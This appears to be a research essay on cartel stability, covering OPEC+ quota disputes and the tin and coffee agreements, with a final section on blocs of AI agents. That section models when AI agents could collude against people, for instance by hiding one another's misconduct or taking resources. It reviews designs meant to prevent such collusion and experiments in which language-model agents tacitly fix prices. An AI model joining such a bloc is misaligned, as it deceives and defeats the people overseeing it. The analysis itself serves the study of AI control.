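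Iraq's threat to leave is weaker than the UAE's was. If Iraq pumped the 4.9 million barrels a day that the consultants think it can, a fall of about 10% in the price would wipe out the extra revenue from exceeding its quota. At 5.2 million it could bear a fall of about 15%, compared with 30% for the UAE. The capacity dispute therefore affects both the quota Iraq can claim and how seriously the others should take its threat to leave. Iraq's need for cash makes the threat more credible. An Iraqi official told Reuters that other members, including Saudi Arabia, didn't face the same economic pressures, and a government short of money may leave for a small gain now even if it loses more later.

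On 30 November, the day after the ministers met, The Korea Times' *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership amid capacity clash, sources say* (2026) reported that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its membership rather than giving it up. In a call before the meeting, Saudi officials had rejected Iraq's request for a higher quota. By 1 December, the Iraqi oil ministry had denied that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving, according to EconoTimes' *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota* (2026). Neither account is conclusive, because the official who described the plan spoke anonymously and the ministry had reasons to deny it.

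### The meeting of 29 November 2026

Press reports disagree about what the ministers decided. TASS's *OPEC+ Maximum Sustainable Production Capacity assessment to be over by April 2027* says they endorsed the assessments. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, report that the meeting failed to agree on key issues after Iraq held up the review. Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) calls the outcome a postponement.

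OPEC's statement, quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), supports parts of each account. The ministers did "endorse the outcome" of the assessment as a reference for determining the 2027 baselines, but they also noted that some countries had asked for further talks with the consultants, which must end by the end of March 2027. They left the decision on output levels to their next meeting, on 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allows.

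The ministers therefore adopted the method but delayed the numbers, and they published no table of capacities. The capacities are only a reference for baselines that still have to be set. Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, said that the ministers would approve the countries' maximum levels in June, according to Interfax's *Решение об объемах добычи ОПЕК+ примут на заседании 6 июня или раньше*. If he is right, even the capacity figures are still open to bargaining. Kazakhstan has also disputed its result, and it has struggled to keep within its quota.

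Delegates told Reuters that current targets would stay in place for the first quarter of 2027. OPEC's statement, unlike earlier ones, listed no quotas for the coming year. The members lose little by waiting while the war limits what they can sell. Leon expects OPEC+ to start 2027 more than 2 million barrels a day below its combined quotas, and a member that can't fill its quota gains nothing immediately from a larger one.

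This will change if the Gulf reopens. Several members will then want to recover lost sales at the same time, in a market that Leon already expects to be oversupplied by 1.5 million barrels a day. The UAE plans to raise its output gradually once tankers can pass freely. The remaining members will have to make room for that oil as well as divide the cuts among themselves.

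## Tin and coffee agreements that could not be renegotiated

OPEC+ can put off a quarrel over shares until its next meeting. In the 1980s two other agreements between governments, for tin and for coffee, broke down because their members couldn't settle on new terms in time. Both included buying countries as well as selling ones, so the buyers had a say over prices and quotas.

### Supporting the price of tin

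The first International Tin Agreement took effect in 1956, and five more followed. *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990) describes how they worked. The members set a price band, at first £640 to £880 a tonne, and the International Tin Council in London tried to keep the market price inside it. The Council held a buffer stock of tin and cash. Its manager bought tin when the price fell to the floor and sold it when the price reached the ceiling. The Council could also limit members' exports. Producers and consumers each had 1,000 votes, and most important decisions needed two thirds of the votes on each side.

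Some countries dredge tin from gravel, while others, such as Bolivia, mine it from underground rock. Rogers (1990), in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy*, reports that in the 1970s the highest-cost producers had costs three times those of the lowest-cost ones. Nearly all of Bolivia's mines were expensive, and Brazil's became the cheapest in the world. The Council kept expensive mines open by holding up the price, much as a share of sales kept the high-cost firm in business in the 20-and-40 market. Rogers argues that this stopped production from moving to the cheapest mines and gave owners less reason to cut their costs.

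By the late 1970s Bolivia and other high-cost producers wanted a high price band and generous export quotas for themselves. Many consuming countries thought the Council should only smooth out price swings. The United States, which joined in 1976, sold tin from its strategic stockpile, and Malaysia secretly bought tin to push the price up. When the sixth agreement began in 1982, neither Bolivia nor the United States took part. Bolivia could still benefit from the others' export limits, as Angola later did with OPEC's. Partly because of these departures, the remaining members contributed enough for only 20,000 tonnes of buffer stock instead of the planned 30,000.

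### Brazil's growth and the default

Demand for tin was barely growing, and in 1981, during a recession, the world consumed only 85% as much as it produced. The Council nevertheless raised its price band late that year, and in April 1982 it imposed strict limits on exports. Members cut their exports by almost 40% for three years, but other sellers replaced much of what they held back. Brazil, which had never joined, raised its exports by more than half in 1984, to 14,278 tonnes, over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about the same amount.

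Producers in the agreement asked Brazil to join or at least restrain its exports, but it refused. If Brazil had accepted a 40% cut in 1984, it would have sold about 8,600 tonnes, and the price would have had to rise by two thirds to keep its revenue the same.

The buffer stock manager bought almost 61,000 tonnes of tin between 1982 and 1984, partly with borrowed money. Banks lent 70% to 75% of the value of tin the Council pledged as security, and the manager used the loans to buy more tin and pledge that too. At 75%, each tonne the Council owned outright could eventually support loans for three more. If the Council had borrowed to that limit, a 25% fall in the price would have reduced the value of its tin to the amount it owed.

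Exchange rates hid the danger for a while. The Council set its floor in Malaysian ringgits, which were linked to the US dollar, but borrowed mostly in pounds. As the dollar strengthened, the floor in pounds rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. This made new purchases more expensive but also raised the value of the tin the banks held as security. When the pound recovered in April and May 1985, the security lost value and the banks asked for more. Rogers cites a study by Anderson and Gilbert suggesting that the floor might have held if the dollar had kept rising.

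On 24 October 1985 the Council announced that it couldn't pay its debts. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (Prest, 1986) puts the default at almost £900 million, and Mallory gives a similar figure. Rogers gives more than £300 million, perhaps after subtracting the value of the tin the Council held. Tin traded at £8,330 a tonne the day before the default, fell to £6,000 within weeks, and later fell below £4,000.

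The member governments denied that they were liable for the Council's debts, and the English courts agreed. In December 1989 the governments settled with the creditors for a fraction of the claims. The buffer stock had also run out of money in 1958, but the Council didn't become insolvent then because it had no bank debt. Members gave the Council the power to borrow in the third agreement, in 1965.

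### Outsiders, the price target and the members

The tin surplus began before Brazil was a large producer. World production exceeded consumption by a total of about 110,000 tonnes between 1978 and 1983, according to Rogers. In 1979 Brazil mined only 6,645 tonnes, less than 4% of world consumption. The Council's price floor was too high for a market that wasn't growing, so the Council would have needed export cuts or growing stocks to defend it even without new competitors.

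Producers outside the agreement then made the problem much worse, but the price target had helped to create them. The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong* reports that the price rose from $3,700 a ton in 1972 to $16,700 in 1981–82, which encouraged production outside the agreement. Inflation accounts for part of that rise. Smugglers, rather than Brazil, supplied about half of the extra tin that undermined the export limits in 1984, so cheating inside member countries caused some of the damage.

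Differences among members mattered mainly because they kept the Council from correcting its mistake. In 1985 Canada, a consuming member, recommended a lower floor. Malaysia opposed any reduction and had enough votes to block one alone. In March the members compromised by letting the buffer stock manager trade below the floor without lowering it. In September the producers' own association agreed to plan a £60 million rescue, but the money never arrived.

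Bolivia's departure probably did less harm than Malaysia's veto. Bolivia was a declining producer, and its exit left the agreement with somewhat less money and control over supply. The strongest challenge came from Brazil, which never had a quota under the agreement. Tin is therefore weak evidence that a rising member breaks up a cartel. It is better evidence that members with different interests can leave a bad price target in place.

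Prest concludes that commodity agreements need realistic prices and control of most production to survive. According to SUNS (1987), delegates from developing countries instead blamed a lack of finance and argued that a proposed international fund for commodities would have prevented the collapse. More money would have let the Council buy tin for longer, but its stocks would have kept growing unless demand recovered or the floor price fell. The historian John Hillman, in a book described in Shanghai Metals Market's *Economic History* (2010), warns against treating the Council's failure as proof that commodity control can't work.

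UNCTAD's *Market Situation and Outlook for Tin, 1994* (1995) describes how high-cost mines closed after the collapse, with Brazil and China gaining ground at the expense of Bolivia, Malaysia and Thailand. Brazil mined about 44,000 tonnes in 1988, more than six times its 1979 output. The producers' association tried again to limit supply from 1987, but *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (Thoburn, 1994) finds that sales from Brazil and China did much to make those efforts ineffective.

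### Coffee quotas and milder beans

In coffee, Brazil, the largest producer, defended its old share against other members that wanted more. Exporters and importers signed International Coffee Agreements in 1962, 1968, 1976 and 1983. The 1962 agreement based each exporter's quota on its past share of world exports (Foli 1995, *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*). This protected established producers and limited newer ones, especially in Africa. Quotas were in force for much of the period from 1963 to 1989, but not from the end of 1972 to 1980 or during a shortage in 1986 and 1987.

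Importing countries helped enforce the quotas by checking certificates of origin at customs, which a cartel of sellers couldn't have done alone. They could also veto quota changes, which needed two thirds of the votes on each side. Under the 1962 agreement, Brazil had 346 of the exporters' 1,000 votes and the United States had 400 of the importers' 1,000 (Pichop and Kemegue 2005, *International Coffee Agreement*), so either country could block a change alone.

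Brazil grows mainly unwashed arabica beans. Colombia and Central America grow milder, washed arabicas, and Africa grows mostly robusta, which is cheaper. In the 1980s American demand moved towards gourmet coffee, whose retail sales rose from $210 million in 1983 to an estimated $675 million in 1989. Because each country had its own share of the total, the quotas also fixed the mix of beans, and American importers complained that they couldn't buy enough mild beans.

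Adjusting the total quota didn't solve this. Members raised or lowered it according to an average of the prices of mild and robusta beans. If mild beans rose by 20 cents a pound and robusta fell by 20 cents, the average and the quotas stayed the same. When the average rose, every exporter's quota increased, including those of countries whose coffee was not in short supply.

### Brazil defends its share

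A drought in 1985 cut Brazil's next crop from a normal 28 million bags of 60 kilograms to 16 million. Prices nearly doubled, and members suspended the quotas. During the suspension, Colombia and other producers asked for larger shares of any future quotas, and the United States supported them. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Says It May Pull Out of Coffee Cartel* reports that at a meeting in London in April 1986, Paulo Graciano, the president of the Brazilian Coffee Institute, rejected any reduction in Brazil's share, and Brazil threatened to leave.

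Graciano argued that the countries asking for larger shares were relying on stored coffee, which would run out before Brazil's production recovered. This was a reasonable reply to claims based on the drought, because Brazil's trees would produce normally again, but not to claims based on gourmet demand, which was still growing. By the 1986 talks, Brazil's strength had changed in one way that was temporary and another that looked lasting, and each side had reason to emphasise the change that favoured it.

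According to the Los Angeles Times, Brazil's quota had fallen only from nearly 33% to 30% of world trade since the agreements began, but the fall may have been larger. Exporters' votes depended mainly on their quotas, and Brazil's 346 votes imply that it had about 40% of the total in the early 1960s. Foli cites American officials who expected the 1976 agreement to lower Brazil's share from 38% to 31%. If these figures are comparable, Brazil had given up about a quarter of its share by 1986, though the other exporters could still say that the adjustment was too slow.

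Talks failed again early in 1987, and members did not bring the quotas back until that October. Pichop and Kemegue report that the rules now tied quota changes partly to exports and stocks, but that these changes were small. Shares responded only slightly to lobbying.

A quota was worth fighting over because exporters could sell coffee above it only to countries outside the agreement, at a much lower price. Between 1981 and 1988, Indonesian coffee sold for an average of 109 cents a pound to members and 56 cents to non-members. That difference is about $70 a bag. Brazil exported 17.5 million bags in 1988, so by this rough measure, losing a tenth of its quota would have cost it about $120 million a year.

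### The failure of July 1989

More than a year of talks on a new agreement left Brazil and the United States far apart, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact*. On 4 July 1989 the members abandoned the quotas. Brazil, Colombia and Mexico sold large quantities, and prices fell. The highest New York price dropped from $1.29 a pound in 1989 to 90 cents in 1990. On the 16.6 million bags that Brazil exported in 1990, that difference comes to more than $850 million, about seven times what it would have lost by giving up a tenth of its quota.

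Brazil's refusal therefore looks like a costly mistake, unless it expected the others to give in or thought the agreement would fail anyway. By the talks of March 1993, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Grounds for a Price War*, Brazil had agreed to the selective adjustments in favour of premium coffees that it had earlier resisted. But importers still didn't agree to new quotas, so Brazil's refusal can't have been the only obstacle.

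### Cheap coffee outside the agreement

Foli gives sales to non-members as much weight as the dispute over types of bean. The 1976 agreement, whose quota rules the 1983 agreement kept, based up to 30% of the total quota on stocks, so countries with more coffee in storage got larger quotas. Like the Norwegian cement cartel's rule on capacity, this rewarded members for producing more than they could sell. They sold much of the surplus cheaply to non-members, and some was then smuggled into member countries. Importing members paid about twice as much as countries that had refused to join.

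The agreement set penalties for exporters that exceeded their quotas, but Foli finds that the organisation failed to impose them. For the first two violations, an exporter's later quotas were to be cut by 110% of the excess. If prices stayed the same and the cut came a year later, this would deter only exporters with an annual discount factor above about 0.91. After a third violation, the exporter could also lose its vote and its membership.

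The disputes over shares and cheap sales were connected, because a country whose output had outgrown its quota had more coffee to sell elsewhere. Revising the shares could have reduced the surplus in some countries, but it couldn't have removed the surplus altogether, because total production exceeded what members would buy at the supported price. The 1993 proposals would have extended quotas to sales in non-member countries, forcing exporters to sell less overall.

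Pichop and Kemegue put more weight on the United States. President Kennedy's government supported the 1962 agreement partly because it feared that economic failure in Latin America would spread communism. Pichop and Kemegue argue that important members no longer had this motive by 1989, and they repeat a claim that the fall of the Berlin Wall marked the end of the coffee agreement. The Wall fell four months after the quotas ended, so its fall can't have caused the failure, although relations with the Soviet Union had been improving for several years.

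Later events provide better evidence. In 1993 a Brazilian exporter said the United States was taking part only as a "special favor to Colombia", in return for help against cocaine trafficking. By then producers had accepted changes in shares and controls on cheap sales, but they still couldn't get a treaty. This suggests that American reluctance was enough to prevent a new agreement in 1993. The United States may have been more willing in 1989, when it still negotiated over changes to the rules.

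### What the quotas were worth

Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that the coffee agreement raised the price 75% above the Cournot price between 1965 and 1989, which transferred about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries. The Cournot price is the one that would result if each exporting country chose how much to sell on its own, without a treaty. He attributes four fifths of the later fall in prices to the lapse of the agreement.

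These estimates are consistent with each other. A price 75% above the Cournot price must fall by about 43% to return to it. If that was four fifths of the total decline, prices fell by about 54%. The highest New York price fell by 59%, from $1.31 in March 1988 to 54 cents in 1992. Igami's figures depend on his model of how countries would have competed without quotas, and the agreement period includes years when quotas weren't in force.

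Such a large gain should have made it easier for exporters to compromise, because each had so much to lose. But the money came from consumers, whose governments also had to approve the treaty. The United States would have paid more for coffee under the quotas however exporters divided them, so it had an economic reason to let them lapse and needed a political reason to stay.

### How long a treaty should last

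Koremenos (2002), in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, considers states that expect their bargaining power to change but often can't predict how. She argues that they can allow for this by carefully choosing how long a treaty lasts and when they may renegotiate it. This addresses the commitment problem without requiring a rising member to promise restraint forever.

A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose that each negotiation costs the members 50, and that outdated terms cost them nothing in a treaty's first year, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, and so on. A five-year treaty then has the lowest average cost, 18 a year. If the cost of outdated terms rises four times as fast, the best length is three years. If negotiating instead costs four times as much, the best length is ten years. A 10% chance that talks fail, at a cost of 1,500, has roughly the same effect,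 because it adds 150 to the expected cost of each negotiation.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a later article by Koremenos, tests similar predictions on a random sample of international agreements. States are more likely to limit a treaty's length when they are more uncertain and more risk-averse, and less likely when setting a limit is more burdensome. Her 2002 article uses coffee to illustrate two implications of the theory. The table shows the record of the four coffee agreements.

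| Agreement | Term | Main rule for quotas | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 5 years | Shares based on past exports | Members signed a new agreement |
| 1968 | 5 years | Total rises and falls with the price | Producers couldn't agree on quotas after the dollar lost value, and the quotas lapsed in December 1972 |
| 1976 | 6 years | Part of each share depends on stocks | Members signed a new agreement |
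| 1983 | 6 years | Almost unchanged | Members abandoned quotas in July 1989 |

The short terms and repeated changes fit her theory. Members expected conditions to change, so they avoided long commitments and used the new agreements to revise the rules. The end in 1989 is also compatible with her theory, which is about how states choose a treaty's length and doesn't imply that every renegotiation will succeed.

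Two of the four agreements ended without new quotas, which counts against the more hopeful claim that well-chosen clauses let cooperation survive changes in power. The 1983 agreement may have been badly designed, since members kept most of the 1976 rules while demand was changing, but the same could be said of any treaty that failed. The random sample doesn't settle this, because it tests which terms states choose, not whether those terms make cooperation last. The theory also doesn't fully cover a change in American priorities, because renegotiation can divide gains differently but can't keep a member that no longer gains from the treaty.

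The tin agreements also usually lasted about five years, and members could change the price floor at any time, but this helped little while Malaysia could block a reduction. When tin members failed to agree, the old floor stayed in place and the Council kept trying to defend it until the banks cut off its credit, whereas a failure to agree on coffee ended the quotas and exporters bore the losses at once.

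## Unequal AI agents: the case for fragile blocs and the experiments so far

The coffee quotas needed the consent of importing countries, whose consumers paid for them. Some researchers worry about a cartel that would not need such consent because its members would be AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies already let such agents bargain for them. Walmart uses them to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Much more capable agents might form a bloc, a group that acts together and shares out what it gains, and work against people's interests, for example by hiding one another's misconduct or taking control of resources. Such a bloc might not last, partly because its members, like those of most cartels, would be unequal.

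### The argument

A bloc of AI agents gains something by shutting people out, and its members have to divide the gain. Each member can instead leave and deal with people, who might offer it money, computing power or a promise to keep it running. Some members would get better offers than others. As in a cartel, the bloc holds together only if every member gets more by staying than by leaving, and it breaks up if the members' strengths shift and they can't agree on a new division.

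An agent's running cost is what it spends on computing for each task. Its capacity is the computing power it controls, which limits how many copies it can run. Its patience depends on how far ahead its goals reach and how long it expects to keep operating. If its developer has a 10% chance of replacing it each month, its monthly discount factor is at most 0.9, as it would be for a firm with the same chance of failing. But if the agent cares about results rather than its own survival, and expects its replacement to pursue the same results, this risk gives it no reason to be less patient. Skill has no single counterpart among firms. It lowers the cost of a task, improves the terms an agent can get from people, and may help it catch a member that cheats.

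Suppose three agents gain 100 a month as a bloc, which needs all of them to succeed. Separately, they would earn 35, 20 and 10 a month by dealing with people. People also offer a one-off reward of 100 to the first member that exposes the bloc, after which each agent deals with people on its own. A member with outside option O and discount factor δ stays if its share is at least

100(1 − δ) + δO.

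With a discount factor of 0.9, the three agents need 41.5, 28 and 19, a total of 88.5, so the bloc can hold. If the strongest agent's outside option rises to 50, it needs 55 and the total rises to 102. The bloc then fails, although its members would still earn 20 a month more together than apart. It would also fail if the outside options kept their original values but the weakest agent's discount factor fell to 0.7, because that agent would then need 37, bringing the total to 106.5.

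Inequality alone doesn't cause these failures. Three equal agents with outside options of about 21.7 would need 29.5 each, again 88.5 in total. But an even split doesn't work for unequal agents, because it gives the strongest only about 33, less than it needs. The case for fragile blocs therefore depends on unequal agents finding it hard to agree on unequal shares, or to revise them later, as many cartels did.

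The argument also assumes that the members want different things, and that they believe people will keep their side of a deal. Copies of one model that all want the same outcome have nothing to divide, and agents that don't trust people have no real alternative in dealing with them.

### Preventing collusion by design

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of an earlier report of his, that designers can stop even highly capable AI systems from colluding. He is answering a common objection to having AI systems check one another, that smarter-than-human systems would inevitably cooperate against humans.

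According to Drexler, AI systems can collude more easily when only a few have to take part, when the scheme can survive some defections, and when the systems have similar histories and objectives. Collusion is also easier when they communicate freely, interact repeatedly, see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. The opposite conditions make collusion harder, and Drexler thinks they often suit good engineering anyway. For example, several different systems could compete to propose plans while others look for faults, so a single honest critic could expose a deception.

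Designers can also give a fixed model a series of separate problems and no memory of earlier ones. This removes the future rewards that hold a cartel together. In the three-agent example, it would be like setting every discount factor to 0, so each agent would need the whole 100 to stay.

Unequal strength plays only a small part in this argument. Drexler mentions differences in capability, but his design relies more on differences in objectives, information and roles, which the designers choose. He concludes that people can build systems that don't collude, which leaves open whether unequal agents would stop cooperating if nobody designed them to. His conclusion is less reassuring about agents that many companies release onto the internet, where no single designer controls which of them communicate or how often they interact.

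### Why coordination might be cheap

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI, expects AI systems to coordinate much more easily than people do. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared two AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce their contracts, and some good deals fail because each side knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but the merged company then has trouble getting its own staff to serve its aims. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than companies, because two AI systems could create a single new system to act for both.

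In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concluded that AI systems that can merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on them to preserve human laws for that purpose. Dai also concluded that safety measures could put a system at a disadvantage if they prevent it from coordinating. For example, a system that lets people shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't.

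*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023), a question on a discussion forum, disputes the premise that AI systems will coordinate well. It argues that they may not have explicit goals that could be combined. Reading another system's code might tell them as little as brain scans tell people about one another, and testing a copy of another system would be as hard for them as it is for us. Dai replied that systems that improve themselves will probably end up with explicit goals, because such goals are harder for others to manipulate. He also argued that even systems without explicit goals could jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs.

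Easy coordination would mainly solve the problem of enforcement. If the three agents in the example could bind themselves not to betray the bloc, each would need only its outside option to stay. The bloc would then survive the strongest agent's improvement, because 50, 20 and 10 add up to 80. The agents would still have to agree on how to divide the remaining 20. Dai's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that agents can't trust one another than against the claim that they will disagree over shares.

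### Pricing experiments with identical agents

No experiment has created the kind of bloc that worries Drexler's critics, but researchers have put AI agents in charge of competing sellers. In the usual market, the cheaper seller attracts more buyers but not all of them, so sellers make some profit even when they compete.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues used this market to study Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), pairs of identical programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts before returning to high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that this result held when the sellers had unequal costs. Other researchers dispute whether such programs are really colluding. Some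 of the high prices may arise because the programs stopped experimenting before learning that lower prices were more profitable.

Fish and colleagues repeated the test with language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. They told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit, and the agents soon settled on high prices without communicating. The wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents often expressed concern about price wars in their written plans. They also colluded when one seller's product was better than the other's.

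A study by Lin and colleagues, which Lee also summarises, suggests that unequal costs can even help agents collude. Its agents sold two products, and each agent had a lower cost for one of them. Each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. The difference in costs gave them an obvious way to divide sales without paying each other, as it can for firms that compete in several markets.

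### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues tested other differences between two sellers with identical costs. They started from a grim-trigger model in which both sellers charge the same price. In their experimental market, each seller earns about 34 per period at the monopoly price and 22 by competing, in hundredths of the paper's units. A seller that cuts its price to the competitive level while the other holds firm earns about 37 once. The agreement then needs a discount factor of at least

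(37 − 34)/(37 − 22) = 0.2.

If the rival notices a price cut only a quarter of the time, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 0.25 × 12) = 0.5. The less patient seller decides whether the agreement holds, because the model includes no way to give it a larger share.

The agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The prompt gave each agent its cost and a discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. In each round an agent saw its last plan and up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits, and usually its rival's prices too. It had to work out how buyers respond to price. A game ended when the prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Each pairing played ten games.

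| Pairing | Average price | Above competitive price | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One agent can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Language model and fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | Never settled |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | Never settled |
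| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

A short-sighted partner cut the price increase by more than half. In a typical game, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. By the demand formula in the paper, these prices earn them about 26 and 30 per period, compared with 33 each for two patient agents. The short-sighted agent therefore got the larger share by charging less. It may not have been cooperating, however. An agent that cared only about the current round would charge about 1.55 against a rival at 1.65, so much of the 10% price increase probably came from the patient agent keeping its own price high.

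Missing data had a slightly larger effect. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed near 1.60 and didn't respond when its rival tried a higher price. The better-informed agent then settled at 1.55 and earned about 28 per period, compared with 25 for its rival.

The games against Q-learning programs came closest to competition. Two such programs trained against each other before one of them faced a language model. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program's price kept jumping, so the language model cut its own. Keppo and colleagues count this as a failure to collude because prices never settled, although the 8% in the table looks better for the sellers than the 7% for unequal data. For the games that didn't settle, the table gives the lower of the two final prices.

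### A larger model and a smaller one

The last row of the table fits least well with the claim that unequal skill breaks up collusion. The larger and smaller models settled on almost the same price as two large models did, although they took more than twice as long. In the game that Keppo and colleagues examined closely, the larger model kept its price fairly steady early on, while the smaller one experimented and then gradually moved towards that price. They call this a leader-follower pattern. Because one agent set the target price, the two didn't need to find it together.

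The larger model also got more of the profit. Once the smaller model had settled on a price near 1.80, the larger one moved to about 1.75. At those prices, the larger model earned about 34 per period and the smaller one about 30. Two large models playing each other earned about 33 each, so in this game the stronger agent gained a little from having a weaker partner, at the partner's expense.

This is evidence that a modest difference in skill need not prevent collusion, but it doesn't show whether a large one would. The two models come from the same family and had the same costs, data and instructions. The account of leading and following rests largely on one game and on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal why they chose their prices.

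Keppo and colleagues also tried GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, with five games per pairing. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% when one was short-sighted and 42% when one had less data. The price charged by the two patient agents was far above the monopoly price, and they lost so many buyers that each earned only about 24, barely more than by competing. At 36% above the competitive price, the average pair would earn about 33 each. Unequal patience therefore lowered the price but probably raised the sellers' profits. The researchers read these results as support for their main result, but the members' gain is what matters for a bloc, so these games don't show that inequality would weaken one.

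Adding patient agents had a clearer effect. Three settled almost as fast as two, four took 542 rounds, and five never settled. The paper puts the price increase at 11% with four agents and 3% with five, but it measures both against the competitive price for two sellers. Lee's calculation for the same market gives a competitive price of only 1.33 with four sellers, so the increase was about 23%. The monopoly price is also higher with four sellers, and four agents got about 40% of the way to it from the competitive price, compared with over 70% for two. Larger numbers did hinder collusion, as Drexler expects, but by less than the paper's 11% figure implies.

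### Mixing models from different companies

Lee put four sellers in this market and varied which models ran them, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Each of the eleven combinations played 20 games of 200 rounds, and the agents couldn't communicate. Lee reports the results on an index that is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit.

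In markets where every seller used the same model, Claude scored 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24 and GPT −0.15. GPT's score was negative because its sellers' prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost their buyers, not because they competed hard. Identical agents could also agree on a bad price. In four games, all the Gemini sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they had all chosen in the first round, and earned less than half the competitive profit.

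Mixed markets had an average collusion score of 0.31, against 0.40 for single-model markets, but the difference could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude together scored 0.92, higher than either alone, probably because Claude starts at a lower price and kept Gemini from stopping too high. The market with one seller of each model scored only 0.02. Lee treats this as the only mixture significantly less collusive than the single-model average, but the difference is not significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which found that pairs from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs.

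Lee's results differ from Keppo and colleagues' on who profits. Gemini settled at the highest price, and in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and sold more. After the first 30 rounds, it lowered its price in response to only about a fifth of new undercuts. In that respect it resembled a cartel whose outsiders sell all they can just below its price. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes a similar pattern among five GPT-4 sellers. The leading firms cut their output, which kept prices up for everyone, and the gains were unequal.

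In Lee's markets, the leader helped the others by holding up the price but earned less than they did, while in Keppo and colleagues' game the larger model both led and undercut. A leader that keeps earning less than its followers has a reason to stop leading. Neither study ran long enough, or gave the leader a good enough alternative, to show whether it would stop.

### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

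Agents in the pricing games can divide profit only through their prices, but Liang and Xu had agents negotiate openly. A buyer who knew how strong demand was and a seller who didn't took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. The study used nine models and 9,840 negotiations.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its weaker GPT-5-mini reached a deal in all 480 of their negotiations. The stronger model got 65% of the gain as seller and 52% as buyer. It also held out longer as seller than the weaker model did. In an experiment by Anthropic that Liang and Xu describe, stronger agents trading their users' belongings likewise sold for more and bought for less.

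The advantage didn't hold between models from different companies. Alibaba's strongest model in the study, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to top models from Google and OpenAI, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67% as a buyer. A general ranking of skill may therefore be a poor guide to the shares members of a mixed bloc would accept.

Patience, which the prompt set, mattered more than skill. In the negotiations between GPT models, the buyer's share was about 67% when it was the patient side and 26% when the seller was. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in shares to patience, but all the factors they varied explain only about 15% of the total variation.

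The splits were also more even than theory predicts. When the seller was patient, the buyer got 40% instead of the predicted share of about 13%. When the buyer was patient, it got 71% instead of 91%. In a one-off deal, this only makes the split fairer. In a bloc, the same evenness could give a strong member less than it would earn outside, and so a reason to leave.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested outside options more directly. Its agents bargained over a price after learning whether they had a good alternative to the deal and how urgently they needed one. Most ignored this information. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and the models tended to concede more when their position was strong. If such agents formed a bloc, the division might have little to do with what each could earn alone. That would make agreement easier at first but give more members a reason to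 leave later, although agents that overlook their alternatives might not notice it. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may use their position better. Liang and Xu found that their weakest group of models accepted deals that lost one side money in 19% of negotiations, while their strongest group accepted none.

### Shares, exits and changing strength

These studies compare pairs of agents that are unequal from the start, and none changes an agent's strength during play. Costs, data and patience stay fixed, so no agent outgrows terms that once suited it, the way Dow and the United Arab Emirates did.

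The studies also test how agents divide a gain separately from whether they keep to the division. In the pricing games, agents can undercut each other but can't discuss quotas or pay each other. In the negotiations, they agree on explicit terms, but the game ends there, so neither side can break the deal later. Agents in the pricing games can't leave the market or turn to people for a better offer, so their outside option is the profit from a price war. The agents also pursue goals set by the prompt, and a formula simulates the buyers.

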